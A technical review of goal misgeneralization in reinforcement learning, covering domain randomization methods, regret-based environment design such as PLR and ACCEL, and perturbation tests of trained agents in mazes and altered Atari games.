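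Mehta and colleagues first tried this on a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly. They varied only the strength of its main engine, from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making landing harder. The sampler began by choosing values almost evenly, then concentrated on strong engines, and moved to weak ones once the agent had mastered those. The resulting agent landed nearly as well across the range as one trained only on hand-picked hard values from 8 to 11. An agent trained on uniformly drawn values failed with the weaker engines.

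Because the sampler relies on unusual behaviour, it can find some proxies but miss others. If floor type were a listed parameter in the pill maze, an agent that followed the floor would turn the other way when the floor changed, and the sampler would quickly find such levels. But an agent that runs right in CoinRun behaves the same wherever the coin is. Unless the record includes the coin's position, the discriminator cannot distinguish levels with a displaced coin from ordinary ones, and the sampler gets no signal to propose them. Methods based on *regret*, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets there, avoid this particular problem.

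### Maximizing entropy directly

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn the widening of ranges into an optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the distribution with the highest entropy for which the agent still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\theta, \phi) \ge \alpha.$$

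Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's settings, $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of the parameters, $\mathcal{G}$ is the probability of success and $\alpha$ is the success rate that the designer requires. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the strength of a random network.)

ADR uses half of its episodes to test bounds, and each full buffer adjusts only one of them. DORAEMON instead estimates the success rate under a new distribution by reweighting ordinary training episodes. If the new distribution makes a heavy box twice as likely, an episode with that box counts double. DORAEMON can therefore adjust every parameter at once without extra tests. A limit on the size of each change keeps the estimate reasonable, and if the success rate drops below $\alpha$, the algorithm looks for a nearby distribution that brings it back up.

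Tiboni and colleagues compared the methods on a robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target without knowing where the box's centre of mass was. They randomized 17 parameters, 14 of which were the friction and damping of the arm's joints. On the real arm, DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, an older method that fits the distribution to a given target range in 14, and ADR in 8. Policies trained without randomization succeeded in 4, and those trained on the full ranges from the beginning never succeeded.

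The required success rate also affects whether training discourages reliance on a proxy. Tiboni and colleagues use 50%, because some combinations of parameters may be impossible for any policy. If the list for the pill maze included whether the floor matches the pill, entropy would be highest when the floor matched in a random half of episodes. A policy that follows the floor would still succeed in that half and meet the requirement, so DORAEMON could include many levels where following the floor fails. Ordinary training can then discourage the agent from following the floor. With a required rate of 90%, the floor could mismatch the pill in at most 10% of episodes until the agent learned to look for the pill. A lenient requirement may therefore be better at exposing proxies, as long as someone has listed the right factor.

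All three algorithms leave that job to the designer, along with a few others.

| Method | What it adjusts | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | The width of each range | The parameters, a calibrated starting environment and two performance thresholds |
| Active Domain Randomization | How often it samples each part of the ranges | The parameters, their ranges and a reference environment |
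| DORAEMON | The shape of the whole distribution | The parameters, their outer limits, a test of success and a required success rate |

The test of success can miss the same factor that the parameter list omits. If the test is whether the agent reaches a certain return, as in most of the experiments by Tiboni and colleagues, then an agent that simply runs right passes it in every CoinRun level with the coin at the end.

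### Adding factors to the list

More recent work has changed how algorithms vary the listed parameters much more than how those parameters are chosen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that ADR can adapt only the parameters that someone has selected. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) still starts from named parameters with preset limits, such as a body mass between 0 and 200 for a four-legged robot. Language models can also help set ranges, but a better range for friction does not randomize a factor that is missing from the list.

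*Continual Domain Randomization* (2024) comes closer to letting the parameter list grow during training. Most methods need all their parameters at the start, but this one begins without randomization and then trains on a few parameters at a time, using techniques that keep the policy from forgetting what it learned from the earlier ones. In reaching and grasping tasks on a real robot, policies trained this way matched or beat policies trained on all the parameters together. A designer who noticed a suspicious factor halfway through training could presumably add it without starting again, but the method doesn't search for new factors itself.

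A checklist can make that search more systematic. *AgentRobustBench* sorts its disturbances for language models that use software tools by the part of the task they affect: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what happens when it acts, and the reward. The reward category led to the inclusion of misleading tool descriptions that bias the agent's choice of tool, which a list of technical faults might well have missed. Going through the same four categories for CoinRun might lead a designer to ask where the reward comes from, and so to consider the coin's position.

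Some roboticists are making their lists shorter. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a robot trained with far fewer randomized parameters than a comparable recent project, but with wider ranges for each. The shorter list was easier to tune. The team also found that randomizing the strength of the motors' response had no clear benefit in the real world. But a real-world trial can't rule out a proxy if the relevant factor stays constant during the trial. For example, randomizing the coin's position in CoinRun training would seem to achieve nothing if every test level had the coin at the end.

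## Searching for levels where the agent fails without naming the proxy

When an agent runs past a displaced coin in CoinRun, it gets less reward than it could. An algorithm that searches for such shortfalls would find these levels without anyone first identifying the right-hand wall as the proxy.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced this approach. It treats training as a game between the agent and an *adversary*, an algorithm that picks the training levels. The agent learns to maximize its return, while the adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that ordinary domain randomization is the special case in which the adversary assigns every level the same value and so picks at random.

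### Why the adversary maximizes regret

Write $V(\pi;\ell)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect in a level $\ell$. Its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell).$$

In the pill maze, a policy that follows the floor has zero regret when the floor matches the pill's side. When the floor doesn't match, the best policy gets a reward of 1 and this one gets 0, so its regret is 1 and the adversary picks that level.

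Picking the levels where the agent's return is lowest can select impossible levels, such as one where the pill lies behind a solid wall. Regret is 0 in such levels, since even the best policy gets nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried picking levels by lowest return in a maze where a simulated mouse looks for cheese. In most runs, about 80% of the levels that the adversary collected had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely got any reward.

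The aim of training is then *minimax regret*, a policy whose worst-case regret is as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is any distribution over the available levels, and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret under it.

### Two theorems about rare levels

Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing levels. A policy that pursues the proxy scores 0 in these levels and 1 in all the others, so it averages 0.99, while the best possible average is 1. Training never finds the exact optimum, because it has limited time. If training can end at any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it can end at the one that pursues the proxy.

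Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share after deployment, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, meaning how far below the optimum training may end. In each distinguishing level, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that

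- comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training,
- pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment,
- falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

In the example, if every level after deployment is distinguishing, the policy loses all the reward it could have earned. The theorem shows that training could end at such a policy, not that it will.

Under minimax regret, the same policy is no longer near-optimal, because the adversary can pick only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is 1, a hundred times its average loss in training. A policy is near-optimal here if its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole level, so some policy plays every level perfectly and the lowest achievable value is 0. A near-optimal policy therefore falls at most $\varepsilon$ short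 of the best possible return under every distribution of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. This guarantee, their second theorem, doesn't depend on $\alpha$. If the adversary only comes within $\delta$ of the highest regret, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything. Suppose some levels hide the pill in one of two closed boxes, with no clue which. Every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two arrangements. An adversary can keep choosing these levels forever. If it does, nothing in training corrects a proxy that causes a regret of 0.4 in other levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning does stall this way, and proposed an algorithm that keeps improving the agent in the remaining levels.

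A small regret isn't necessarily harmless, either. An expected shortfall of 0.01 could mean a slightly slower route every time or a total failure once in a hundred attempts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects more generally that distance from the best outcome can't separate beneficial results from harmful ones, and proposes comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent.

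### How PLR and ACCEL pick levels

No practical adversary can search every distribution of levels. The 2020 paper's algorithm, PAIRED, trains a network to generate levels and a second agent, the *antagonist*, to play them. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first agent's. This rewards the generator for levels that are hard but possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it also gives the generator an incentive to help the antagonist. Generators trained this way also tend to produce levels that are too similar.

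*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps useful levels in a buffer and reuses them, rather than training a generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that trains the agent only on levels from the buffer. This version repeats these steps:

1. About two thirds of the time, generate a batch of new random levels, run the agent in them without training it, and estimate its regret in each.
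2. Otherwise, draw a batch from the buffer, favouring levels with high estimated regret. Train the agent on these levels and update their estimates.
3. Keep the levels with the highest estimates, up to 4,096 of them.

PLR can only replay levels that the random generator has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes new levels out of old ones. After each round of training on the buffer, ACCEL copies the levels it has just used and makes random edits to each copy. It then runs the agent in the edited levels and stores those with high estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 12 small edits per copy, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position.

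ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, which is only partly true when the agent has learned a proxy. If a mouse has learned to go to the corner of the maze, moving the cheese out of the corner can raise its regret from 0 to nearly 1. But once the cheese is elsewhere, adding or removing a wall usually leaves regret high. ACCEL can therefore turn one distinguishing level into many, even if its edits could never have produced the first.

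Both algorithms need an estimate of regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two.

- The *max-latest* estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level, minus its current average there. It needs no knowledge of the task.
- The *oracle-latest* estimate replaces the highest return so far with the best possible return, which a separate program computes exactly.

In a maze, the oracle finds the shortest path to the cheese. If the path takes $d$ steps, the best return is $0.999^{d-1}$, because the reward shrinks slightly with each step. A realistic task would rarely allow this calculation. The oracle stands in for better estimators that someone may develop later.

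### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three 13 × 13 mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, each with a proxy they knew about. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which plain randomization worked |
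|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with plain domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish. So they could navigate the mazes but had learned the wrong goal. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these mazes.

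The regret-based methods mostly needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them taught the intended goal when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, the random generator would give ACCEL only about 16 distinguishing levels to keep and copy in a run of 200 million steps, assuming one new level for each of the 256 simulations that ran in parallel.

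Each of the other combinations failed below a certain share, although the second theorem contains no such threshold. An adversary can replay a distinguishing level only after encountering it. PLR with the max-latest estimate, the simplest combination, was the least robust.

Every method gets the same number of training steps, but the regret-based methods also have to run the agent in levels it doesn't train on, so their runs in the two cheese mazes took about 80 minutes instead of 40. But the extra computing time doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with plain randomization for up to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped following the proxy. At lower shares, the extra training helped less and less, and the agents never did as well as most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

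The thresholds also depend on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six identical layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish in one layer too, even plain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. Each extra layer made plain randomization more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods performed about as well throughout. A designer therefore can't assume that 1% or 10% is a safe share for another task.

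An agent that does well on average can still fail on some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. They found positions where an agent still failed, although agents trained with the stronger methods generally handled more of them.

### When the regret estimate misses the proxy

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than plain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance, which makes the highest return so far a poor estimate of the best possible return.

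Suppose the best policy opens three chests in some level, but the agent makes such long detours for keys that it opens only two before time runs out. If this happens on every attempt, its highest and average returns are both 2 (ignoring the small penalty for delay), so the estimated regret is 0 while the true regret is 1. The adversary drops the level and fills its buffer with others. ACCEL makes this worse by copying those other levels.

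This is an awkward weakness in a method for finding proxies, because the more consistently an agent follows a proxy, the less often it happens to get the return that would expose the failure. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner may never reach the cheese, while one that wanders a little on the way will sometimes find it.

Other estimators have a similar problem. *Learnability* scores a level as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so it favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. A distinguishing level that a proxy-following agent solves 1% of the time scores 0.0099, while a merely difficult level that it solves half the time scores 0.25. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in relation to goal misgeneralization.

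*Positive value loss* scores a level by how much the agent's returns exceed its critic's predictions. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) interprets a gradual fall in this score across the buffer as a sign that the critic is becoming accurate and the agent has less to learn from those levels. But if the buffer contained no distinguishing levels, the score would fall in the same way for an agent that had learned a proxy.

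Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied another kind of rare level. Their mazes contained a key and a locked door, but few randomly generated mazes forced the agent to use them. When PLR used positive value loss or an estimate similar to max-latest, it did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. Mead and colleagues devised *maximised negative advantage*, which scores a level by how far the agent's results fall below the best the critic predicted along the way. With this score, PLR did far better and outperformed the other existing methods they tested.

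This might also help with proxies. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent that ran past a displaced coin to an empty wall would get much less reward than the critic predicted, and the level would score highly. But Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved, to keep out impossible ones. An agent that always follows its proxy never solves a distinguishing level, so this rule would discard the levels the adversary should keep. Their experiments test skill, not proxies, so they don't show which effect would matter more.

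Another option is to estimate the best return from a different agent, as PAIRED does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies this idea to a trained football-playing agent. Its algorithm, MADRID, alters game situations and keeps those where the agent falls furthest short of a reference policy. In one, the agent shot into its own goal. The comparison works only if the reference policy doesn't share the proxy. Two agents trained on the same CoinRun levels might both run past the coin, so the difference between their returns would be close to 0.

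### What the adversary can reach

An adversary can search without a named proxy, but it needs access to a level where the proxy fails. If the generator produces no distinguishing levels, PLR has none to replay. ACCEL also edits levels, but in their main experiments Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed only edits that could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The edits could move walls or the mouse, for example, but not the cheese.

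The researchers then compared these edits with three alternatives, which show how much depends on the editor.

| Last step in editing a level | Effect |
|---|---|
| None, so the level keeps its type | With the oracle, did well at every share above 0; with max-latest, failed at low shares and did poorly in Keys and Chests |
| Redraw the level's type, making it distinguishing with probability $\alpha$ | Did worse, because most copies of a distinguishing level turned back into ordinary ones |
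| Redraw the type in about 65% of cases | Generally fell between the two above |
| Move the cheese to a random square, or choose at random whether keys or chests are scarce | Filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha = 0$ |

The method in the last row succeeded with either estimate of regret. But its editor could move the cheese to a random square, which is target randomization. A designer who thought of allowing that edit could also have randomized the cheese's position directly.

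If no available level is distinguishing, the proxy policy earns the best possible return in every level, so its regret is always 0 and it is a minimax-regret policy. This doesn't contradict the second theorem, which covers only changes in how often each available level occurs. In a pill maze where neither the generator nor the editor can separate the floor from the pill's side, the adversary can't find a level where a policy that follows the floor fails. The same is true of a policy that follows a feature of the target itself, such as the pill's colour, if no edit can recolour the pill. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general result, that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals can lead to goal misgeneralization.

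Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that the designer can train the agent on distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward in those levels is reliable, though it may not be in such unusual situations. If no such level is available before deployment, they suggest that other methods may be needed, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

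The adversary does take over the choice of how often each available level appears, including levels with rare combinations of factors. Suppose a proxy fails only when two listed factors both take unusual values, each of which comes up once in a hundred levels. If the factors are independent, the combination comes up once in 10,000 levels, far below the shares at which plain randomization worked in the three mazes. A designer could have listed both factors without thinking of the combination, but an adversary with a good estimate of regret could still find such levels and replay them.

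The available levels don't have to include every situation the agent will face. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the generator place the cheese only within a small region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Plain randomization failed regardless of the region's size. Some regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese throughout the maze, though not in every case.

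This suggests giving the generator and editor as much freedom as possible, and newer methods are moving that way. For instance, *SPADE* (2026) uses a score related to regret and generates its own executable environments instead of choosing from a fixed pool. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to become more useful as AI systems improve, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare, high-regret levels.

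But a larger space of levels is harder to search. When Mead and colleagues enlarged their mazes from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, a random maze became much less likely to require the key, and PLR and ACCEL fell well behind even with the improved score. A trained generator, which built each maze piece by piece as the agent explored, did substantially better, but training took about four times as long. The generator was still limited to the walls, keys and doors they had given it.

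## Perturbation tests of trained agents

When an adversary finds a level where an agent earns little reward, the designer still doesn't know what the agent was following there. A *perturbation test* can help to find out by changing one or more environment factors, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. A suspected feature is only a *candidate proxy* until such a test shows that the agent relies on it. The designer needs a trained agent and a simulator with editable levels, but doesn't have to look inside the agent's network or know its training history.

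### The grass and sand experiment

Déletang and colleagues ran this kind of test on two agents in the T-shaped maze with the pill. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor matched the pill's side. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and side.

For each run, the researchers picked one of the two matched mazes at random, then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other arm. They let the agent walk to the end of an arm and recorded its choice. They also tried setting the floor type at random instead. They based their estimates on 1,000 runs.

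| Situation | Choice measured | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill observed on the left | Left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Pill observed on the right | Right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Researchers put the pill on the left | Left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Researchers put the pill on the right | Right | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Researchers laid one type of floor | The side that goes with it | 99.6% | 51.5% |
| Researchers laid the other type | The side that goes with it | 98.7% | 49.7% |

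(The paper's description of the maze pairs sand with left, but its results pair grass with left, so one of the two probably has the labels swapped. The conclusion is the same either way.)

The agents behaved almost identically in matched mazes. The interventions showed that agent A followed the floor and agent B followed the pill.

Causal inference uses different notation for observing and intervening. Let $R$ be the pill's side, $F$ the floor type and $T$ the arm the agent chooses. $P(T = \text{left} \mid R = \text{left})$ is how often the agent goes left in episodes where the pill is on the left. $P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left}))$ is how often it goes left when someone puts the pill there, regardless of where the level generator would have put it. The *do-operator* marks an intervention, which here fixes the pill's side without changing the floor.

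Both probabilities are averages over the floor types, but with different weights:

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid R{=}\text{left}) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f \mid R{=}\text{left}),$$

$$P(T{=}\text{left} \mid do(R{=}\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T{=}\text{left} \mid F{=}f, R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f).$$

The lower equation is the *adjustment formula*. It averages how often the agent goes left on each type of floor when the pill is on the left, weighting each floor by how often it normally occurs. For example, an agent might always go left on sand and right on grass. When an observer sees the pill on the left, the floor is always sand, so the upper equation gives $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$. The lower equation gives each floor a weight of one half, so the result is $1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

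The formula requires knowing what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass. Matched mazes never contain that combination, so someone has to build a maze that does.

### What moving the target leaves open

Moving the pill would have shown that agent A wasn't following it, even if nobody had suspected the floor. But the test wouldn't have identified the floor as the cue, because an agent that followed a poster or a hum would have failed in the same way. Déletang and colleagues note that identifying the factor responsible for such a problem can be much harder than discovering the problem. They could spot the floor by eye in their maze, but they don't expect that to work in general.

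The designer may not need to identify the proxy, because someone who can move the target in a test can often move it in training too. Doing so discourages the agent from relying on any of these proxies. Identifying the proxy matters more when levels with a moved target are scarce or expensive to make.

It also matters when the proxy is a target-attached feature, such as the pill's colour, because the agent then passes the test.

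### A sequence of tests

These considerations suggest an order for the tests:

1. Move the target and leave everything else where it was. If the agent doesn't follow the target, look for a proxy elsewhere in the environment. If it does, test the target's own features, such as its colour.
2. Vary each suspected factor alone, with the target in its usual place.
3. Vary the suspected factors together.
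4. Change the training levels in response to the results, retrain the agent and repeat all the tests.

Factors need to be tested together because an agent may have more than one cue. Suppose an agent ignores the pill and uses the floor to decide which way to turn when the floor is sand or grass. On any other floor, it turns toward the poster, which always hangs on the pill's side. The table compares this agent with two simpler ones, assuming that an agent without a usable cue turns at random.

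| Change to a matched maze | Follows the pill | Follows the floor only | Follows the floor or the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the pill to the other arm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the floor with bare concrete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Take down the poster | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace the floor and take down the poster | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The agent in the last column passes both single-factor tests, so a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it relies on neither the floor nor the poster. Laying the wrong floor instead of bare concrete would make this agent fail. But an agent that goes wherever at least two of the floor, the poster and the pill indicate would still pass. It fails only when the tester moves the pill or changes both cues.

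Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) tested a trained agent on Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies and can jump past them. They used *Toybox*, a set of three rebuilt Atari games that researchers can pause, edit and resume. When they placed the enemies close to the player at the start, the agent did surprisingly well because it used up its jumps early. When they disabled jumping but left the enemies in their usual places, it did about as well as before. When they made both changes, it died quickly under most rules for how the enemies moved. Testing either change alone would have made the agent look better at avoiding enemies than it was.

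Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Twenty factors with two settings each have over a million combinations, so testers usually have to change factors in groups.

Repeating the tests after retraining matters because the agent may switch to another proxy. If the designer responds to agent A by randomizing the floor, the retrained agent might follow the poster instead, and a test that varied only the floor would miss this.

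The tests should also record what the agent does, because a perturbation may expose a mistake without changing the agent's return. In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a reward lay behind a door that was sometimes locked, and a key lay in the room. One agent had trained only with the door closed. When tested with the door open, it still fetched the key 99.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for an agent that had trained with both open and closed doors. Both agents collected the reward in nearly every run, so their success rates did not reveal the unnecessary detour.

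In Space Invaders, the player can shelter under three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them and recorded the agent's positions to see whether it would use the remaining one more. The agent kept to its usual places with or without shields, which suggests that it wasn't using them for cover.

### Altered Atari games

Atari games are a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning, but their source code isn't public, so early researchers had to rebuild them to change them. Witty, Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar for *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In Amidar, the player fills in the lines of a grid by walking along them. In one test, they filled in a single line before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to completing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

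In their Toybox work, Tosch and colleagues also tested a popular claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear a wall of bricks. The claim was that agents deliberately dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. For each brick in the wall, the researchers gave an agent a tunnel that was complete except for that brick, and timed how long the agent took to clear it. The agent quickly cleared the bricks in one central column, but took much longer to clear most others. It hit the ball to the same places regardless of the layout, which is hard to reconcile with aiming for tunnels.

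*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) later altered the original games by editing the console's memory while a game was running, producing 50 variations on 16 games. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on the changed games without further training. They also trained new agents on the changed games and had at least three people play both versions. The table gives average scores for some of the changes.

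| Change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | New agent trained on the changed game | People, original and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 and 6,149 |
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 and −12.8 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 and 29.3 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 and 726 |
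| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 and 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 and 50,000 |

The new agents help distinguish reliance on a factor from the difficulty of the changed environment. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained in the new maze scored about as well there as the original agent did in the old maze, so the new maze was not too hard to learn. The original agent had probably memorized a route. The new agent may have done the same, and testing that would require a third maze.

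The zeros in the last two rows are much weaker evidence of a proxy, because agents trained on the changed games also scored zero. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never reached the end of the level in training, so they never received the reward for it. Kangaroo's manual describes a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, but punching monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points. An agent that punches monkeys is pursuing what the game rewards, and removing the monkeys takes away most of its points.

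*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to more than 224 variations on 33 games and tested several kinds of agent on 17 of them. It focused on changes that make a game easier. Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for an agent's failure at an easier game than at a harder one.

About 130 people tested whether the changes made the games easier. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Agents trained with IMPALA, a method that uses a more complex network, were the most robust of those that learned from the screen image, but they still lost more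 than half of their score in 10 of the 15 games.

The detailed scores help narrow down what an agent depends on. A PPO agent scored 391 in ordinary Breakout and 413 when every brick was red, so it didn't need the bricks' usual colours. It scored 4 when the paddle and ball were red. This variation recolours both objects, so the natural next test would be to recolour each one separately.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The results show that small changes can ruin the agents' performance, but not that an agent in red Breakout was pursuing some other goal. An agent that could no longer detect the ball would also score very little.

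### Impossible states and changes that have no effect

An agent's failure tells us nothing about the agent if no agent could have succeeded. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart. The agent handled most of them, including some it had probably never encountered, but scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally. Breakout has no gravity, so a horizontal ball bounces from side to side forever and never reaches the bricks or the paddle.

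A state can be a fair test even if it never occurs in training. Witty and colleagues distinguish between states that an agent's own policy reaches, states that only other policies reach, and states that no policy can reach from the usual start. An Amidar screen with a distant line already filled in is unreachable, but it still obeys the rules of the game. A screen of random pixels doesn't, and Witty and colleagues would not expect an agent to cope with it. A pill maze with a mismatched floor is like the Amidar example. The training generator never produces it, but an agent that pursues the pill can still get it.

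Rewards alone can mislead in levels where little or no reward is available. Witty and colleagues therefore also compare the return that the agent's network predicts with the return the agent gets. If no agent could earn any reward in a level, an accurate network would predict a return of zero.

A change can also fail to take effect. In the original Amidar, the enemies appear to follow fixed loops stored in a table. If a researcher moves an enemy, the game puts it back on its loop at the next step, so an agent that carries on as before hasn't shown that it can handle the change. Memory edits can fail in the same way. Pong stores the opponent's paddle position in two memory cells, and overwriting one of them does nothing because the game immediately restores it.

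A tester can guard against both problems by checking that the change lasts and that a person, a simple program or a newly trained agent can succeed in the changed level.

### Telling a wrong goal from confusion

Even in a fair test, an agent may do badly because it is pursuing a proxy or because it can no longer act competently. These failures need different remedies, since an agent that can't recognize a red ball may only need more varied colours in training.

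The pill maze results suggest that agent A was following a proxy, not just getting confused in mismatched mazes. It found the pill in nearly all the matched mazes, which made up about half of the runs. If it had turned at random in the mismatched mazes, its overall success rate would have been about 75%. The measured rates were 53.6% and 47.3%, so it must have gone to the wrong arm in nearly all the mismatched mazes.

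Déletang and colleagues tested agents in a wide corridor with a cue at the start that indicated which way to turn at the far end. An agent without memory solved this task almost every time. The researchers suspected that it walked along the wall on the correct side and used that wall to tell which way to turn. When they moved it to the opposite wall partway along, it reached the correct end in only 10.7% of runs for one cue and 0.4% for the other. An agent choosing at random would have been right about half the time. An agent with memory, moved in the same way, was right 99.6% of the time.

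Their test in a square room looks more like a gradual loss of skill. The agent had trained with the reward always in the southern part of the room. In the test, it collected the reward in 98.6% of runs when the reward was in the south, 71.1% when it was in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. Success fell as the reward moved further from its training locations, whereas an agent that ignored the reward and went to a fixed place in the south would probably have failed almost everywhere else. Confirming this would require checking where the agent went when it missed the reward.

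In red Breakout, the ordinary agent's problem seems to have been recognizing the paddle or the ball. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that received simple masks marking the objects' positions instead of the ordinary image. These agents scored 259 in the original game and 256 with the red paddle and ball. The comparison isn't exact, because the mask agents were trained separately and for less time.

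A change is most informative when the competing explanations predict different behaviour. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, one red and one blue, that step left or right together. One chooses at random and the other usually copies it. Watching them doesn't show which one leads, so each has a 50% probability of being the leader. When the researchers forced red to go left and blue went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 50% to 82.3%. If blue went left too, it fell to 36.1% instead.

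The number of runs also matters, especially for proxies that seldom affect behaviour. If changing a factor alters the agent's choice in 1% of levels, a test of 100 levels has a 37% chance of showing no effect. Ruling out an effect of that size with 95% confidence takes about 300 levels. Déletang and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for their estimates, but they recommend that others do so when assessing risk.

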